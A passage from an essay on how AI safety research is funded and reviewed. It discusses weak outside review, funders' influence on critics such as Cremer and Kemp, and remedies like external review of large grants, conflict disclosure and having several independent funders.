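According to Transformer, outside review is weak as well. Many results first appear on LessWrong or as preprints. Membership of the Alignment Forum, a more selective site, depends on the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough to qualify. Language researchers complain that newcomers studying the inner workings of models reinvent old methods because they don't engage with the conferences where those methods appeared. The report also quotes a paper comparing research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, when hopeful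 researchers read too much into what chimpanzees did. According to the paper, a small, overlapping group of authors made most of the claims about scheming.

Defenders have a good reply about peer review, and Transformer largely accepts their argument. Reviewers in machine learning are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Forum posts can attract detailed criticism within hours. But most of that criticism comes from people who share the forum's assumptions, and however quickly they respond, they won't catch a mistake they would all make themselves.

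One example in Transformer's report is less persuasive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of research on models' inner workings on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, finds only about $1 million in grants for this work and about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. If these figures are roughly right, grants can't have done much to make this research popular, though admiration for Anthropic's researchers may have. Transformer's report relies mainly on interviews and anecdotes. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the report is also a small piece of evidence that people can criticise this network while taking its money.

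### Criticising the people who pay

Cremer and Kemp say in a post that their paper *Democratising Risk* went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected them to be sceptical. They lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures could end their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, and some people tried to stop the paper from being published. Cremer and Kemp say they don't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

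Several funders replied in the same discussion. Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to fund serious criticism of the movement's ideas. Another grantmaker promised that the paper wouldn't count against its authors or their institutions. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had given the warning hadn't spoken for the organisation. Other readers thought the paper had annoyed people because it covered too much and argued too little, and that funders are entitled to stop paying for poor work.

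This is Cremer and Kemp's own account of one paper, and nobody has shown that a funder punished them. But fear can have an effect even if no funder punishes anyone. The people who passed on the warnings were senior and evidently believed them. Cremer and Kemp say that others thanked them privately and asked not to be named. Criticism that people withhold out of fear is never published, so the number of published critiques can't show whether fear is keeping people quiet.

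The objection about quality is also hard to assess from outside. A rejection letter would look the same whether the funder found a critic's arguments weak or disliked her conclusions. Even sincere grantmakers may not be able to tell which was the reason, since people generally find arguments against their own views less convincing. Someone independent could get better evidence by anonymously surveying grantees about what they have decided not to publish, or by comparing how often funders renew grants to people who have criticised them and to similar people who haven't.

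### What the remedies cost

Outside review takes time, but a funder can choose which grants to review. Of the 168 grants that the Future Fund's regrantors made, 11 were for $500,000 or more and accounted for $23 million of the $31 million total. Reviewing only those 11 externally would have covered about three-quarters of the money without delaying the other 157 grants, including Leach's. A funder could also ask outsiders to review a random sample of small grants after payment, which would delay nobody. Grantmakers do write somewhat more cautiously about an applicant's weaknesses when a stranger will read their comments. The S-process preserves some candour by letting recommenders talk frankly among themselves, but somebody still has to choose the recommenders.

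Conflict-of-interest rules take little time, but a strict ban on judging friends could leave a small field without any competent judges. Disclosure is usually the better choice, as it is for congressional fellows. It can intrude on privacy, though, and people may not want to list former partners on a form. They could instead tell one person whose job is to handle conflicts, and the funder could publish only that a conflict existed and what it did about it.

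The Future Fund screened for conflicts of interest but kept its regrantors' names secret, so nobody outside the fund could check the screening. Secrecy protected regrantors from flattery and from pitches written to please them. The fund could have published the names after the budgets expired and kept most of that protection.

Having several funders makes it safer to be candid, because a critic who offends one can apply to another. It also limits the damage when a funder fails. Suppose a laboratory depends on one donor who has a 10% chance of collapsing. With two independent donors who each pay half and run the same risk, its chance of losing all its funding falls to 1%, although its chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. Having more funders also means writing more applications and reports.

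This works only if the two donors are really independent. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and governments at least have different worries from technology billionaires. But the next wave of private money may come from a single company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to an essay featured in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, those pledges could be worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in its history. Having seven donors instead of one is a smaller improvement than usual when they are colleagues whose fortunes depend on the same shares and whose company many grantees are supposed to watch.

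Open applications take a lot of staff time and may not bring in new people. The Future Fund spent more than twice as much staff time per dollar on its open call as on regranting, and still heard mostly from people it might have met anyway. An open call does little for people who don't know it exists. The UK AI Security Institute had more success with outsiders when it wrote questions for economists in their own terms. A funder could also pay some regrantors specifically to look in law schools or biology departments, which would keep the speed of a trusted network and extend its reach.

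Publishing in ordinary journals needn't delay research, because researchers can post a preprint on the day they finish and submit it to a journal or conference afterwards. Hobbhahn's three months would therefore mean some extra work for him, but he wouldn't fall behind the research frontier. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* goes further and proposes requiring researchers to share the materials behind their results. Outsiders could then check the claims, but any such rule needs an exception for dangerous instructions, with someone other than the author deciding what qualifies.

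Krueger has asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual places. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they were too busy, and that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper. They could easily solve the last problem by writing the paper with someone who does know how, preferably someone they haven't worked with before.
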